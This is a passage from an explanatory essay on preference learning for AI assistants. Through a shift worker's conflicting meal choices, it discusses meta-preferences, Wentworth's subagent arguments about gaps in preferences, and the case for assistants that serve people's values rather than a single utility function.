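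This is a strong argument against treating time spent as a measure of welfare. Return visits are somewhat better evidence because, in the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, but they show only that the user expects some gain. In the table, the user keeps visiting whether the gain is 10 or 1.

The main difficulty with the two-system model is that it assumes, but can't establish, that the worker's wish for a burger is an impulse. If the evening worker is system 1, the assistant should order salad at every hour, which means counting only the midday choices. But Bernheim and Rangel note that people may judge their needs best when those needs are immediate, so a judgement made further from the meal isn't automatically better.

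### Using the person's views about their preferences

The person may have views about which of their preferences should count. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2019) summary of his research agenda, Stuart Armstrong proposes identifying a person's *partial preferences* (roughly, limited preferences about particular situations) and combining them into an "adequate" utility function. The procedure also takes account of *meta-preferences*, or preferences about one's own preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences.

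If the worker says, "I'm happy to eat differently in the evening," the combined utility function could assign a higher value to salad at midday and to burgers in the evening. If the worker instead says, "I wish I ate in the evening the way I do at midday," the function could give the midday ordering more weight. At its best, this approach resolves the conflict by the person's own standards instead of the designer's.

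The result still depends on how the designer combines the preferences. Suppose the assistant has to choose one dish for all ten meals. For midday and evening separately, it gives the worker's favourite dish 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Averaged over six midday and four evening meals, salad scores 1.2, pasta 1 and the burger 0.8. If evening meals matter twice as much to the worker, salad stays at 1.2, but pasta rises to 1.4 and the burger to 1.6, so the burger comes first. The worker's choices show only the two rankings, so the designer needs another source for the extra weight on evening meals.

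A person's meta-preferences (preferences about their own preferences) may not settle which preference an assistant should serve, since they may also change from hour to hour, or the person may have none. A commenter on *A theory of human values* questions whether it makes sense to force someone's basic preferences into one utility function if they have no meta-preference for doing so. *Full toy model for preference learning* acknowledges that there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one it uses.

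### Does a rational agent need a single utility function?

One argument for merging the orderings anyway is that an agent without a single utility function wastes resources. A trader could profit from someone with cyclic preferences, as in the money pump described earlier. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth replies that this argument rules out cycles but not gaps, which are pairs of options the person doesn't rank.

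An agent might keep whichever pizza it has, pepperoni or mushroom, and never pay to swap it for the other. This agent has no preference between the two, but a trader can't exploit it. It behaves like a committee of two members, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushroom, where each can veto any change. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, although it may need more members. Wentworth hypothesises that people usually behave much like such a committee.

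The shift worker doesn't fit that picture well. If a committee allowed a swap only when both the midday and evening orderings favored it, the worker could never swap, because the two orderings rank every pair of dishes in opposite ways. The worker would eat whatever the canteen served first. Instead, the worker follows one ordering at midday and the other in the evening. This needn't make the worker exploitable. A trader could profit only if the worker had conflicting preferences about the same meal. For example, the worker might pay at noon to change tonight's order to salad, then pay again in the evening to change it back.

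Wentworth later withdrew the claim that gaps are harmless. *Why Not Subagents?* imagines two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any offer to swap their mushroom pizza for anchovy, and David vetoes any offer to swap anchovy for pepperoni. They could agree in advance that John will sometimes allow the first swap and David will sometimes allow the second. If they choose the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, the only overall change is less mushroom and more pepperoni, which they both prefer. The agreement fills the gap in their joint preferences. The post argues that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to keep making such agreements until they act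 as if they had one utility function.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* identifies the extra assumption in the argument for a single utility function, that an agent never passes up a certain gain. The agent with gaps in its preferences avoids losing resources, but that doesn't guarantee it will take every certain gain.

Critics of *Why Not Subagents?* replied that an agent doesn't need the agreement if it plans ahead. It can accept anchovy now if it expects it can swap it for pepperoni later. An agent that doesn't plan ahead won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which offers are coming, and the critics responded that an agent can plan with probabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* sides with the critics, citing work by Thornley and Petersen on agents that avoid exploitation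 by never accepting something worse than an option they turned down earlier.

The post acknowledges that its agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make agreements, and suggests that this would be realistic if evolution or a designer had shaped their preferences beforehand. The argument is therefore stronger as a prediction about what such a process might produce than as proof that having gaps in one's preferences is irrational.

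Even if the argument succeeds, it gives an assistant little reason to merge the worker's orderings. John and David gain from their agreement because they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The worker's two orderings differ on every pair of dishes, so merging them offers no similar gain. Even when people can gain from an agreement, they have to bargain over which complete set of preferences to adopt. An assistant that settled this for them would be deciding whose interests counted more.

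### Serving values instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong target because people construct them from values and reasons. It proposes modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options by several standards, such as health and comfort, weighs these evaluations against each other in the current context, and then acts on the result. Sometimes the second step leaves two options unranked because the person can't say how much one value is worth in terms of another.

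In the earlier example, the worker weighed health and comfort differently at different hours. If the canteen added a lentil stew that was both healthy and comforting, neither ordering of the three old dishes would show where it ranked, but an assistant that knew the values behind those orderings might reasonably suggest it at any hour. Knowing the values could also help the assistant recognize when a preference deserves less weight, for example if the worker had learned to like burgers only because the canteen rarely had anything else in the evening.

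The paper concludes that a general-purpose assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences. Such an assistant would not assume that preferences from one context apply in another. It would help people make informed choices when their values conflict, without pretending to know which option is best. It would also respect the interests of others and let people's values develop without manipulating them.

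For the shift worker, this could mean suggesting salad at midday and a burger in the evening, and asking before placing an order that committed them to one or the other. If the worker said they wanted to eat more healthily, the assistant could mention this in the evening but still order the burger if asked. This seems better than any fixed formula for combining the two rankings, especially as asking about lunch takes little effort.

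However, the assistant still has to find out what the worker values. The paper acknowledges that decisions alone may not reveal this, and suggests that language models could help because they learn a good deal about evaluative concepts from human writing. The assistant could know that the worker values health and comfort and still not know how to weigh them. When someone's values really change, through drift or a deliberate decision, the new values are not necessarily better informed than the old ones. The paper notes that it is not obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

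People can disagree about the norms. One person might want an assistant to remind them of last week's resolution, and another might find the reminder intrusive. The paper leaves it to society to decide what a good assistant should do, and says that the assistant would still need to learn each user's preferences to help them.
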